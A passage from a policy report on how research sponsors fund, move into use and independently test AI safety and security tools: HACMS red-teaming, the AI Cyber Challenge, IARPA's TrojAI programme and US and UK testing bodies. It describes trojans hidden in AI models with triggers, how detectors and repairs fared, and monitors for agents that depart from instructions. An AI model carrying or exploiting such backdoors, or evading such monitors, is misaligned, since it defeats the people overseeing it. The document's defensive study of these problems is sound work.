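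GAO found that DARPA treated transition as a secondary priority. The agency left it largely to programme managers, gave them little training in it, and did not regularly discuss it when reviewing their programmes. GAO recommended adding transition to the existing milestone reviews, expanding the training and sharing more technical data from completed programmes.

The Department of Defense rejected all three changes. It said that DARPA's director already discussed transition throughout a programme, and that short, tailored training suited managers who would soon leave. It also refused to make DARPA use the public data catalogues GAO had suggested. In 2018 a DARPA representative confirmed that the agency planned no further action, and GAO closed the recommendations as not implemented.

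The department's concern about training was reasonable, since a manager with a three-year term has little time for courses. Its objection to the milestone reviews is weaker, because the manager and the agency's leaders already meet to decide whether a programme should continue, and they could ask at the same meeting who will take up the result.

### Why the published rates differ so much

GAO's 2013 review covered 20 Pentagon programmes set up to help technologies reach users. On average, these programmes reported that more than 70% of their projects had reached users. They could choose fairly mature technologies that users already wanted, whereas DARPA starts with ideas that may not work.

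Suppose a research agency funds 100 early ideas and 30 of them lead to working prototypes. A transition programme picks the 20 prototypes that users want most, and 14 of those go into use. The transition programme has a success rate of 70%, while the research agency has a rate of 14% for the same 14 technologies, although the agency took on nearly all the technical risk.

The programmes also counted some projects as successes though they hadn't reached a final user. About a quarter of the projects went to other organisations, such as test centres, for further development. Most programmes didn't track what happened next, so they could count a technology that nobody ever used. GAO asked the department to follow the results for longer, but officials said tracking hundreds of projects would take too much work.

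Another GAO review found a lower rate at the Pentagon's Rapid Innovation Program, which helps bring new technologies into military systems. Of 44 completed projects, half had reached a purchasing programme or another user, though GAO warned it was too soon to judge the programme as a whole.

### Forty years of DARPA's results

The Potomac Institute's study, which DARPA paid for, counted at least 124 unclassified products that passed from DARPA to the armed forces in about 40 years, or roughly three a year. About 50 of these came in the 1990s. The count includes products that a large development programme had adopted but not yet put into service.

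The institute also followed 18 projects that DARPA began in 1991 and found that 12 (67%) had led to a transition. It had expected 18% to 25%, based on how often companies bring new products to market. But nine of the projects were either designed to insert a technology into an existing system or run by groups that included companies. Seven of those nine led to a transition, compared with five of the other nine.

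The counts also depend on how hard researchers look. When the institute studied the 1991 projects closely, it found that its earlier list for the decade had missed half of those projects' successes. Records were poor, programme managers had left, and companies often didn't mention that DARPA had paid for the early work. The true number of transitions could therefore be much higher than 124.

A transition rate also counts a minor component the same as the internet. The institute judged that only six DARPA products, including stealth aircraft and the internet, had dramatically changed how the armed forces work. It included none of the 1990s products, though some may not have had time to show their full effect.

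About 60% of the 1990s DARPA products went directly to a military purchasing office. Another 30% went first to a company that invested its own money, and 10% went to a military laboratory for more development. The products that went through companies had the greatest impact on average, and had also been more mature when they left the agency.

Nearly 90% of the successful 1990s products had reached at least technology readiness level 6, meaning that a prototype had worked in realistic conditions. This suggests that DARPA should take a project that far before handing it over, but the institute had no figures on how mature the failures were, so it could not tell how much difference the extra work made.

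Sometimes a result also needs a powerful supporter. In the early 1960s DARPA spent about $500,000 on 1,000 light rifles for tests in Vietnam. The Army preferred its heavier M-14, but the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, stopped its production and used the money to buy the lighter rifle, which became the M-16. No single official could order every hospital or power company to buy an AI safety tool in this way, although a regulator could require one.

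### HACMS, from a drone to a helicopter

DARPA planned from the start for the results of its HACMS programme to be put into use. The programme aimed to protect vehicles from remote attack by using formally verified software. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) is an insider's account, because Kathleen Fisher started the programme at DARPA, years before she became ARIA's chief executive.

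The researchers worked on pairs of vehicles. One vehicle in each pair was open to everyone on the programme, and the other was a restricted product that only people connected with it could examine. The aircraft team used a small drone and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry pilots. The team developed its methods on the drone, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter. DARPA therefore had a recipient for the methods before it knew whether they would work.

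At the start of the programme, a red team of professional security testers spent six weeks attacking the vehicles, with access to their documents and source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could take control of the drone in flight and crash its operator's computer. The researchers then worked in three 18-month phases, and the red team tested the vehicles again in each phase.

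In the first phase, the researchers rewrote much of the drone's software in a language that prevents common memory errors. They proved that the drone would reject any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. The new version had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code, though it lacked some of the original's navigation functions. The red team tried for six weeks to break in by radio and failed.

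The second phase was closer to real use because the drone also ran unverified software, and few manufacturers can replace all their software. The team added a second computer to the drone to run seL4, a formally verified microkernel (the small core of an operating system). seL4 kept the critical software separate from an ordinary Linux system, which ran an unverified camera program.

The red team then received full control of the Linux side. During one flight it destroyed the camera program, but it could not reach the critical software or disturb the flight. Boeing set up the helicopter's software in a similar way and flew the helicopter 18 months ahead of schedule. The safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

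In the third phase, the researchers added verified software to keep the vehicles inside a set area. In the final demonstration, the helicopter stayed inside its area even when a disloyal maintenance worker had installed malicious software. The researchers also studied how HACMS methods could help other military projects, including ground robots, self-driving equipment for trucks, ship control systems and satellites. Each study produced a report, and some also applied the methods to part of a real system.

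DARPA hoped that military buyers would start requiring proofs in their contracts. Suppliers would then have to learn the methods and could use them in civilian products such as insulin pumps. In 2017 this was still a hope, although companies had begun to adopt seL4, which is free to use. HACMS had shown that the methods worked on a real helicopter, but few buyers had a reason to demand them.

One obstacle was the amount of work needed to prove software correct. The seL4 microkernel has about 10,000 lines of code, but its proof has about 480,000. The team spent two person-years designing and writing the code, then 11 more proving it correct. At the same rate, a program of one million lines would need 1,100 person-years of proof work. A 2006 study estimated that there were fewer than 5,000 experts in these methods worldwide.

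Proofs also depend on their assumptions. The HACMS researchers assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers could not touch the vehicles. In another project, researchers tested CompCert, a formally verified compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), and found bugs in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware. CompCert's proof also did not remove the need for certification, because the compiler still had to meet the aviation industry's rules before manufacturers could use it in aircraft.

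Fisher and colleagues concluded that developers should verify the parts of a system that protect everything else, such as microkernels and compilers. They also advised writing the proof together with the code, because existing software is harder to verify. The methods are therefore easier to use in a new product than in the old systems that many hospitals and power companies run. With its revised programme, ARIA is betting that AI can greatly reduce the cost of proofs.

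### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge offered prizes for AI systems that find and fix flaws in open-source software without human help, and it required the finalists to make their systems freely available. DARPA ran the challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a US agency for health research. Hospitals, banks and public utilities all depend on open-source software, but many of the people who maintain it have little money for security.

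Seven of the 42 teams reached the final, and each received $2 million, according to DARPA (2024). In the final, Team Atlanta won $4 million, Trail of Bits $3 million and Theori $1.5 million, bringing the prizes for the two rounds to $22.5 million. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted (86%) and fixed 43 (68%).

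The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. They fixed 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C programs, CyberScoop reported. C is common in the older software that runs important equipment, so the overall results may not apply to that software.

DARPA gave an average cost of about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* explains that this is the cost of each success, which could be a fix, proof that a flaw existed, or a correct judgement on a bug report. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and AI models, which implies about 2,400 successes. Dividing that total by the 54 planted and real flaws that the systems fixed gives about $6,600 per flaw, more than 40 times the $152 figure. Neither figure includes the cost of building the systems.

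Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), who competed in or helped run the challenge, found in *SoK* that reliability strongly affected the result. Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points and Trail of Bits 219.4, but most of the gap opened after the systems built by Trail of Bits and Theori had stopped working. Another team scored poorly for its fixes because the software that submitted them had a bug. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied standard techniques would have finished in the top three.

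A user would also need someone to check the fixes. When Zhang and colleagues tested two AI agents on the same planted flaws, some fixes passed the automatic tests but were wrong. Reviewing the agents' fixes took people two working weeks in total, while the AI models cost about $340. A volunteer who maintains open-source software may be able to afford the AI system but have no time to review its fixes.

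Four of the seven systems became freely available on the day of the results, and the other three followed. DARPA and ARPA-H also set aside $1.4 million, about 6% of all the prize money described here, for teams that could show their technology in use in critical infrastructure. The winning teams told CyberScoop that they would put most of their prizes into further research or look for ways to sell the technology.

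Team Atlanta has since started OSS-CRS, a project to turn the competition systems into standard tools that others can run. Georgia Tech's *From Competition to Community* reports that the team is working with the Linux Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation, two organisations that support open-source software. These partners could host the project permanently, which a competition cannot do. But so far the project is mainly preparing the systems for wider use. Better evidence of adoption would be the number of software projects that regularly run one of the systems, or the number of its fixes they have accepted.

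### ARIA's plan for after 2027

ARIA faces a similar problem with Safeguarded AI, which is due to end in 2027. In the thesis that replaced Dalrymple's, Nora Ammann sets out three ways in which the programme could have an effect:

- **Direct:** teams paid by ARIA produce verified systems that real users can compare with what they have now, starting with cybersecurity.
- **Through other developers:** researchers and companies use ARIA's open-source tools to build things that ARIA did not fund.
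- **Through example:** working systems with mathematical guarantees persuade engineers, regulators and standards bodies that such guarantees are practical.

The direct effects will be the easiest to measure during the programme. Ammann expects the most important uses to come later, from other developers. ARIA can judge the first group of users against set targets, but it can't identify users who don't yet exist or ask them what they need.

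The tools are open source or available on similarly generous terms by default, so people can keep using them without ARIA's permission. Somebody still has to fix bugs, write instructions, agree standards and decide which changes to accept. Ammann lists this as an open question. A university team could do the work while it had a grant, but a foundation or a group of paying users would be more likely to last. ARIA would do well to choose a maintainer before 2027, while it still has money to offer and the original developers can train their successors.

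Applications may remain private, and ARIA thinks commercial sales could help them spread. But a buyer needs to know that a proof applies to the product it receives, and a company might refuse to show its code to a regulator or a rival. ARIA is therefore also funding research on proofs that others can check without seeing confidential information.

### When AI changes faster than the user

AI tools can become obsolete while they wait for a budget. Suppose a government funds a monitoring tool, and each year there is a 30% chance that a frontier developer releases one that is equally good. If the government's tool reaches users after one year, there is a 70% chance it is still needed. If budgeting, integration and certification take three years, the chance falls to 34%.

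The AI Cyber Challenge shows how quickly a specialised tool can lose its advantage. Zhang and colleagues gave two agents proof of 63 planted flaws and asked them to fix each one. An agent designed for security work fixed 31, while Claude Code, a general coding agent, fixed 33. Both used an AI model that Anthropic had released only six months before the competition's final. The test was easier than the competition because the agents didn't have to find the flaws. Still, a buyer would have had little reason to pay extra for the specialised agent.

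A sponsor can shorten the delay by asking the user to set aside money before the research ends and release it only if the tool passes an agreed test. The user can also request money for a function, such as detecting when agents depart from their instructions, rather than for a particular tool, so that it can switch to a better tool without a new budget request. Much of the integration work would still be useful if the engineers had made the tool easy to replace.

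The evidence for a tool can go out of date even after the tool is adopted. A monitor that catches 95% of departures by one AI model may catch far fewer after the developer updates that model. If certification takes six months and a new model arrives every four, the developer will have replaced the model by the time auditors approve the monitor for it. The power company then has to keep using the old model, rely on a monitor that nobody has tested with the new one, or find a faster way to test.

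The company's contract with the AI developer could require notice of every change and access to the old model for another six months, which would give the auditors time to finish. The company could also rerun a standard set of tests automatically on each new model and save the full certification process for large changes. The maintenance budget would then have to cover keeping those tests up to date as well as maintaining the tool.

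Some safeguards depend less on the AI model. In HACMS, the seL4 microkernel protected the critical software no matter what the red team ran on the Linux side. A power company could confine an AI agent in the same way, and seL4's proof would still hold after a model update as long as the microkernel, its settings and the hardware stayed the same. But this would only limit what the agent could reach. If the agent's job was to schedule repairs, the company would still need to test whether each new model scheduled them safely.

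## Who decides whether the result works?

A power company that buys a tool for monitoring AI agents usually has to trust somebody else's figures for how well it works, and those figures often come from people who gain if the tool succeeds. The developer wants a sale or the next phase of funding. The sponsor's programme manager wants to show that the money was well spent, preferably before a three-year term ends. Even the user may prefer good news, because a manager who has paid for the tool and told the board about it will not want to report that it does nothing.

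A team can report a misleading result without lying. Suppose it builds 20 detectors that only guess at random, and tests each one on the same 12 AI models, half of them sabotaged. Each detector has about a 7% chance of getting at least nine of the 12 right, so there is about a 78% chance that at least one of them will. If one does, the team can truthfully report a detector that scored 75% or more.

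A sponsor can guard against this by paying a separate team to do the testing, as DARPA did with the attack team in HACMS. The testers' pay should not depend on the result. The testers can keep the test data hidden so that the developer cannot choose or adjust a detector to suit it. Publishing the results guards against the sponsor announcing only the good scores.

### How TrojAI tested its detectors

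IARPA's TrojAI programme did all of this. In 2020 it started looking for ways to find trojans, which are hidden behaviours deliberately planted in an AI model. A model with a trojan works normally until its input contains a particular trigger. For example, if a model guards a computer network, an attacker could train it to ignore any traffic carrying a certain mark. Many organisations use models trained by others and have no way to inspect the training data, so IARPA wanted detectors that could examine the finished model. In 2022 it extended the programme to cover removing trojans as well.

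*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, states that universities and companies built the detectors. NIST tested them with help from three contracted laboratories: the Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories. Over the programme, the testers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans.

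For each round, the testers divided a new batch of models into three sets. They published the training set and told the teams which of its models had trojans. The test set stayed on NIST's computers. A team sent in its detector as a sealed software package, NIST ran it with no internet connection, and the score went up on a public leaderboard. Teams could try again roughly every 12 hours and might gradually learn about the test set from their scores, so the testers kept a third, "holdout" set to check for this. Researchers outside the programme could enter too.

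NIST decided not to send the teams the test models and ask for answers, because researchers might have worked out the answers by hand and IARPA wanted an automatic detector.

Testing on hidden models revealed some misleading results. In a 2021 image-recognition round, three successive entries from one team did very well on the training models but poorly on the hidden ones. The team's next entry did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and it met the round's target. In the cases the testers examined, scores on the test set were not much better than on the holdout set, so repeated attempts had apparently not revealed the answers.

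The scoring rule also caused trouble. At first it heavily penalised confident wrong answers, so teams learned to cap their detectors' stated confidence, which improved their scores without finding any more trojans. The programme then switched to AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen model with a trojan than to a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

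### What the detectors achieved

The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in the numbers that make up a model. It is fast but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards to reconstruct the trigger, or the output the trigger is meant to produce. It needs much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful of the two. The table gives its best reported score in five of the rounds.

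| Type of model | Date of round | Models in test set | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Finding objects in images | August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Spotting malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models comes from only 12 models. If six were clean and six had trojans, a detector that guessed at random would have a 1 in 924 chance of ranking them perfectly, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But six clean models would provide even less evidence about false alarms than the 81 harmless prompts did for the nuclear classifier. A detector that wrongly flagged 39% of clean models would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the six.

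One of the winning teams, led by Purdue University, also tested its detector on 125 language models and reported an average AUC of 0.98, against 0.61 for rival methods. That is a much larger sample than NIST's, but the team made 113 of the models itself, so the NIST result is more trustworthy. The team also says its detector scored 1.00 on a revised version of the round at the first attempt, with no adjustment.

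The language-model round had included only trojans whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. An attacker who can try a trigger repeatedly might accept a less reliable one, and such a trojan may be harder to notice. The testers then ran four detectors with perfect scores on models with less reliable triggers. The results varied widely, and the worst was roughly as good as guessing. A similar check on an earlier round, with models that answer questions about a text, lowered the typical score by less than 0.05. The weakness therefore does not affect every detector, but a user could not have known from the leaderboard which ones it affected.

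Detectors that worked on image models often failed on language models until the team had done a lot of extra work.

Removing a trojan was harder than finding one. The testers scored each repair on the share of the trigger's success rate it removed, multiplied by the share of the model's ordinary ability it kept. For example, a repair that cuts a trigger's success rate from 90% to 18% removes 80% of it. If the model keeps 95% of its ability, the score is 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76. The testers also scored repair methods on models without trojans, giving full marks for leaving them unharmed.

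In one snapshot of the language-model leaderboard, the best entry scored 0.52, and the triggers still worked about 66% of the time after the repair. Another entry cut this to about 41%, but its models scored 25% on a four-option exam, no better than guessing. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a trojan completely without damaging the model, or be certain that a repaired model is clean.

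False alarms remained a problem throughout. Some came from what the programme called natural trojans, shortcuts that a clean model picks up by itself. A model that has seen cows only in fields may rely on the grass to recognise them. Finding such a shortcut is useful because an attacker could exploit it, but flagging it as a trojan misleads a user who wants to know whether somebody sabotaged the model.

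The programme's largest models had about nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and many commercial models have far more. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem because there are too many possible inputs to search for triggers.

IARPA's programme manager, the testers and the developers wrote the final report on TrojAI together. They concluded that the programme achieved its main aims, and they had a stake in that conclusion. But they report the failures in detail, and NIST released many of the models, so other researchers can test the claims.

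### Why a good score may not be enough

Suppose a government agency checks every AI model it downloads with a detector that catches 90% of bad models and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. About half the models in TrojAI were bad, but nearly all of the agency's models will probably be good, so false alarms could outnumber real ones, as with the nuclear classifier. The table shows the results for 10,000 models.

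| Share of models that are bad | Bad models caught | Good models flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

The detector is the same in every row, and its AUC stays the same because AUC does not depend on how many of the models are bad. The agency therefore could not tell from a high leaderboard score that about 85% of its alarms would be false if 1% of its models were bad.

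Whether that matters depends on what the agency does with the flagged models. If an expert can check each one for $2,000, checking all 585 would cost $1.17 million, or $13,000 for each bad model found. That may be worth paying for a model that helps run a power grid. But if no expert can tell which flagged models are bad and the agency discards them all, it loses 495 good models to avoid 90 bad ones.

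The agency could instead run a second detector on the flagged models. If the second detector is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 81 of the 90 bad models and about 25 of the 495 good ones, so 77% of the final alarms will be right. But the agency will then miss 19 of the 100 bad models instead of 10. A bigger problem is that the two detectors may well make the same mistakes, since a natural trojan could set off both. The TrojAI testers found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, though the improvement was less consistent on the holdout models. This is another reason to fund rival methods.

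Testers can make their results more useful by reporting how many false alarms a detector raises at the setting a user would choose, and by testing it on many more clean models. The extra models take a lot of computing time if the testers have to train them. Even the simpler image models in TrojAI took five to ten hours each on a powerful AI chip, so training 500 more clean ones would take a single chip at least 2,500 hours.

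### The US centre for testing AI models

A government may also want independent tests of the models that AI companies release. In the United States, a small centre within NIST, part of the Commerce Department, is mainly responsible for this. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and that officials said dropping "safety" reflected a shift towards innovation and standards. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using President Trump's preferred term for AI, "Super Intelligence".

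NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties. The centre makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and tests their models for risks to national security, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It also looks for hidden malicious behaviour in AI systems from rival countries, the problem TrojAI worked on. But it is the industry's main point of contact in government as well, and it is supposed to protect American technology from burdensome foreign regulation. These promotional duties give it some reason to avoid finding fault with the industry's products.

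The centre has little money. It received $10 million in the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Michael Kratsios, the president's top science and technology official, told Congress in July that the centre could use more because the experts it needs can easily earn more at companies. A bill that would make the centre permanent would provide $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million.

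It also has no permanent director. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, then replaced him with Chris Fall before Burns had finished joining. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the White House stepped in to remove Burns four days into the job, which some attributed partly to White House hostility towards Anthropic. Fall resigned after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took charge of the centre as well until the department could find a successor, according to Morris in *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*.

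In June the administration told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that the instruction came from officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and would apply while the government carried out a new executive order. Officials also made the centre take down an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and xAI. The centre continued to test models for use inside government. It may not have stopped publishing entirely, because NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June.

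Without published reports, outsiders cannot check the centre's methods or find out when the government ignores its advice. No law obliges officials or companies to act on the centre's findings. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's newest models days before the government put export controls on them, yet had little influence on the decision.

### Closer to the White House

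On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by the technology news site The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November, two former officials said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

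Critics fear that the centre will lose its independence. They told the Associated Press that officials close to the president might change or suppress findings that the technology industry disliked. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, added that treating model safety as a national security issue favours secrecy and pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

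Supporters expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed why the centre's leaders should be closer to the people who make decisions about AI. This argument is somewhat persuasive, since the centre's tests had little influence when it was further from those people.

Both sides could be right, because the centre's advice might have more influence in private while the public learns less about it. The clearest sign of independence would be a published report that embarrassed a leading American company or contradicted the White House. If the centre publishes nothing, nobody outside government can tell whether it is still independent.

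In August, the administration finished a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced AI models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had not released it.

The government is also asking companies to arrange more of the checking themselves. On 3 December it met companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a review by independent board members by 31 January 2027. These auditors are separate from a company's engineers, but the company still chooses and pays its auditor. The Associated Press points out that AI companies can limit what outside evaluators see and stop using them.

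### The UK institute that both tests and funds

The UK's AI Security Institute has more than three times as many staff as the US centre and much more funding. Transformer reports almost six times as much funding, and the Associated Press about eight times, which would mean roughly $60 million to $80 million a year.

Like the US centre, the UK institute depends on companies for access and has no direct regulatory power. But Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities that the UK institute had discovered and none that the US centre had. Companies therefore seem to give the UK institute enough access to find serious faults, and some of those findings become public.

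The UK institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with other agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. These ties have not stopped it from making its findings public, which suggests that a testing body can work closely with a head of government and still report what it finds.

The institute also pays outside researchers, through its Alignment Project, to study alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. It makes sense to combine this with testing, because the testers see which safeguards fail on the newest models and can direct money towards the gaps. They can also warn researchers early when a method that works on a small model is unlikely to work on a large one.

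The institute has a conflict of interest when it judges something it paid for. Suppose it funds a method for monitoring AI agents, an AI company adopts the method, and the institute then tests the company's model. If the testers get past the monitor, they show that their colleagues funded a weak safeguard. The testers may also share the researchers' assumptions and miss an attack that an outsider would try. Funding and testing also compete for money and expert staff, and an urgent test of a new model will usually take priority over a long research project.

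This conflict affects only tests of safeguards that the institute has funded, so it is a weak reason to split the institute in two. In TrojAI, IARPA paid for both the research and the testing but gave the two jobs to different organisations, and the developers never saw the hidden models. Similarly, the UK institute could keep testing AI models in general but ask another body to test any method that comes out of the Alignment Project, against a pass mark agreed before the work begins. The US centre already has an agreement to share research and testing with the institute, and would be a natural choice if it were free to publish its findings.

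## How do AI developers gain influence over a sponsor, and what limits it?

An AI company can influence a sponsor without breaking any rule. It knows more about its models than the sponsor does, decides who may study them, and hires people who leave the sponsor's staff. Some of this influence is useful, because a sponsor that never listened to developers might pay for work they had already done. Economists and political scientists have studied when such influence becomes capture, though mostly at regulatory agencies.

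### Theories and tests of capture

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argues that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. A favourable rule is worth a lot to a few companies, while its cost is spread across so many people that each has little reason to fight it. The same is true of a research budget. If a sponsor wastes $40 million on work that only one company wants, each of 100 million taxpayers loses 40 cents. Spreading the loss makes a failed project bearable, as Arrow and Lind argued, but it also leaves few people with a reason to check what the money bought.

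Stigler thought established companies would usually rather have rules that keep rivals out than receive cash, because subsidies attract new competitors. An AI company with billions of dollars in revenue has little reason to care about a $1.5 million grant. It may care much more about a safety test that regulators could later adopt, especially if its own models already pass and a smaller rival could not afford to run it.

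*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, 1991) models an official who may find evidence about a company's costs that the politicians in charge cannot see. The official can hide this evidence but cannot invent it. The company therefore has a reason to reward the official for staying silent, perhaps with the prospect of a job.

Suppose a monitoring tool will cost either $10 million or $20 million, with equal probability, and only the company and the sponsor's programme manager know which. If the manager reports the truth, the sponsor pays $15 million on average. If the manager always claims not to know, the sponsor has to offer $20 million, and the company keeps an extra $10 million whenever the cost is low.

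Laffont and Tirole conclude that a government facing this danger should leave companies less to gain from secrecy, even if that is less efficient. Here the sponsor could agree to pay actual costs. If looser control raised those costs by a fifth, the sponsor would pay $18 million on average. That would save money only if the manager would otherwise hide a low cost more than 60% of the time.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, argues that people diagnose capture too readily. Under its test, a critic must first say what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute, and then show that decisions repeatedly moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. The critic also needs evidence that the industry intended this shift and did something that could have caused it.

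Capture is strong if the public would be better off with no policy at all, and the sponsor should then close the programme. If the policy still does some good, capture is weak and the sponsor should repair the programme.

Requiring intent protects companies from unfair accusations, but it can miss a slower kind of influence. In the same book, James Kwak describes cultural capture, in which officials adopt an industry's views because they respect or identify with the people in it. A programme manager who trained alongside a company's researchers may sincerely share their views on which risks matter.

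### What sponsors need from AI companies

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study linked to the research organisation RAND, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how the AI industry influenced US policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, 10 influence over academics and nine companies' management of information. The experts were talking mainly about regulation, and their beliefs are weaker evidence than a record of changed decisions. The study also predates the current US administration, so it is now a historical account.

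Companies' private knowledge can affect funding. ARIA cancelled part of Safeguarded AI because it expected frontier models to acquire the necessary abilities anyway. A company could lead another sponsor to do the same by hinting that it will soon release a tool with the abilities that sponsor is funding, whether or not it does. ARIA's programme director could compare his own impressions with METR's published measurements, but a sponsor that has only the company's word should ask for a demonstration before it cancels anything.

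A company that controls access to its models can steer a research programme even when every official is impartial. Suppose researchers send a sponsor ten proposals to study how a company's model works and ten to test it for dangerous capabilities. The company grants access to nine of the studies and five of the tests, and the sponsor funds every project that has access. If the next year's 20 proposals split in the same proportion as this year's awards, and the company grants access at the same rates, the programme keeps shifting away from testing for dangerous capabilities.

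| Round | Share of proposals that are dangerous-capability tests | Share of funded projects that are such tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 36% |
| 2 | 36% | 24% |
| 3 | 24% | 15% |

The sponsor could prevent this by agreeing on access before it chooses projects, with terms that cover any project it selects. It could also pay for research on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Researchers would then not need a company's permission, though they may not be studying the most capable systems.

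Computing power creates a similar dependence, sometimes on a different company. The US National Science Foundation is putting $75 million into a project led by the Allen Institute for AI to build fully open AI models for science. These models should make scientists less dependent on companies that keep their models closed, but the chip maker NVIDIA is providing slightly more than half of the project's support, $77 million. Publicly owned computers are one way to avoid this dependence. The UK's Sovereign AI unit, for example, gives companies access to supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge, according to ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains with new £500 million startup funding*.

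### AI Forge

DARPA's AI Forge programme brings AI companies into the design of safety research. It began with the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for a programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. DARPA was to lead it with NSF and the US centre for testing AI models. In January 2026 the organisers held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials. DARPA says the participants agreed on the challenges researchers should tackle.

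DARPA published the first 15 challenges in June and promised to revise them every six months. By late November, the programme's website had a shorter list with a fourth area, assurance, according to *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* by GovSignals, the company that runs the website.

| Area | First list | Revised list |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Causes of behaviour, long-running failures, automated explanations, AI agents, AI for science | Predicting failures, establishing their causes |
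| Control | Steerable models, records of origin, secure confinement, live intervention, predictive tests | Enforcing limits, steering as conditions change, controlling automated research |
| Resistance to attack | Corrupted training data, adaptive attackers, groups of agents, continual learning, benchmarks | Withstanding adaptive attackers, recovering from an attack |
| Assurance | None | Checking science beyond human expertise, maintaining assurance over time |

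Universities lead the projects. In its request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA expected to make several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to a year. The first round had a lower limit of $1.5 million, including labour and overheads, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. Teams estimate their computing and AI model needs separately.

Each university may send in one proposal per round. Riverside Research, the outside administrator, passes the proposals to a Governing Council, which invites some teams to present their ideas and then chooses the winners. Riverside Research negotiates their contracts, and the teams later demonstrate their results to the council.

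The programme appears to have money. A Pentagon statement reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age* lists AI Forge, with "$40 million" beside it, among joint interests with NSF. All of that would fund about 26 projects at the first-round limit. But in late August GovSignals counted 129 participating institutions and no active projects, and its website still named no winners in late November, so outsiders can so far judge only the programme's design.

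#### What restrains the companies

The White House had chosen the three original areas before the workshop, though AI companies had sent it their own proposals while it was writing the plan. Eight companies with competing interests attended the workshop alongside agencies that wanted tools they could use, so a topic that suited only one company would have had few supporters.

The research money goes to universities, and Riverside Research signs the contracts. Universities may include industry partners if Riverside Research approves them. DARPA also wants the results shared under permissive open-source licences, and told universities to take part only if they could accept this. Companies therefore cannot buy exclusive control of the results.

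A permissive licence usually lets companies build the code into a closed product without publishing their improvements. That may be a good outcome if the product becomes safer, but the public has then paid for work the companies might have funded themselves.

#### What gives them a say

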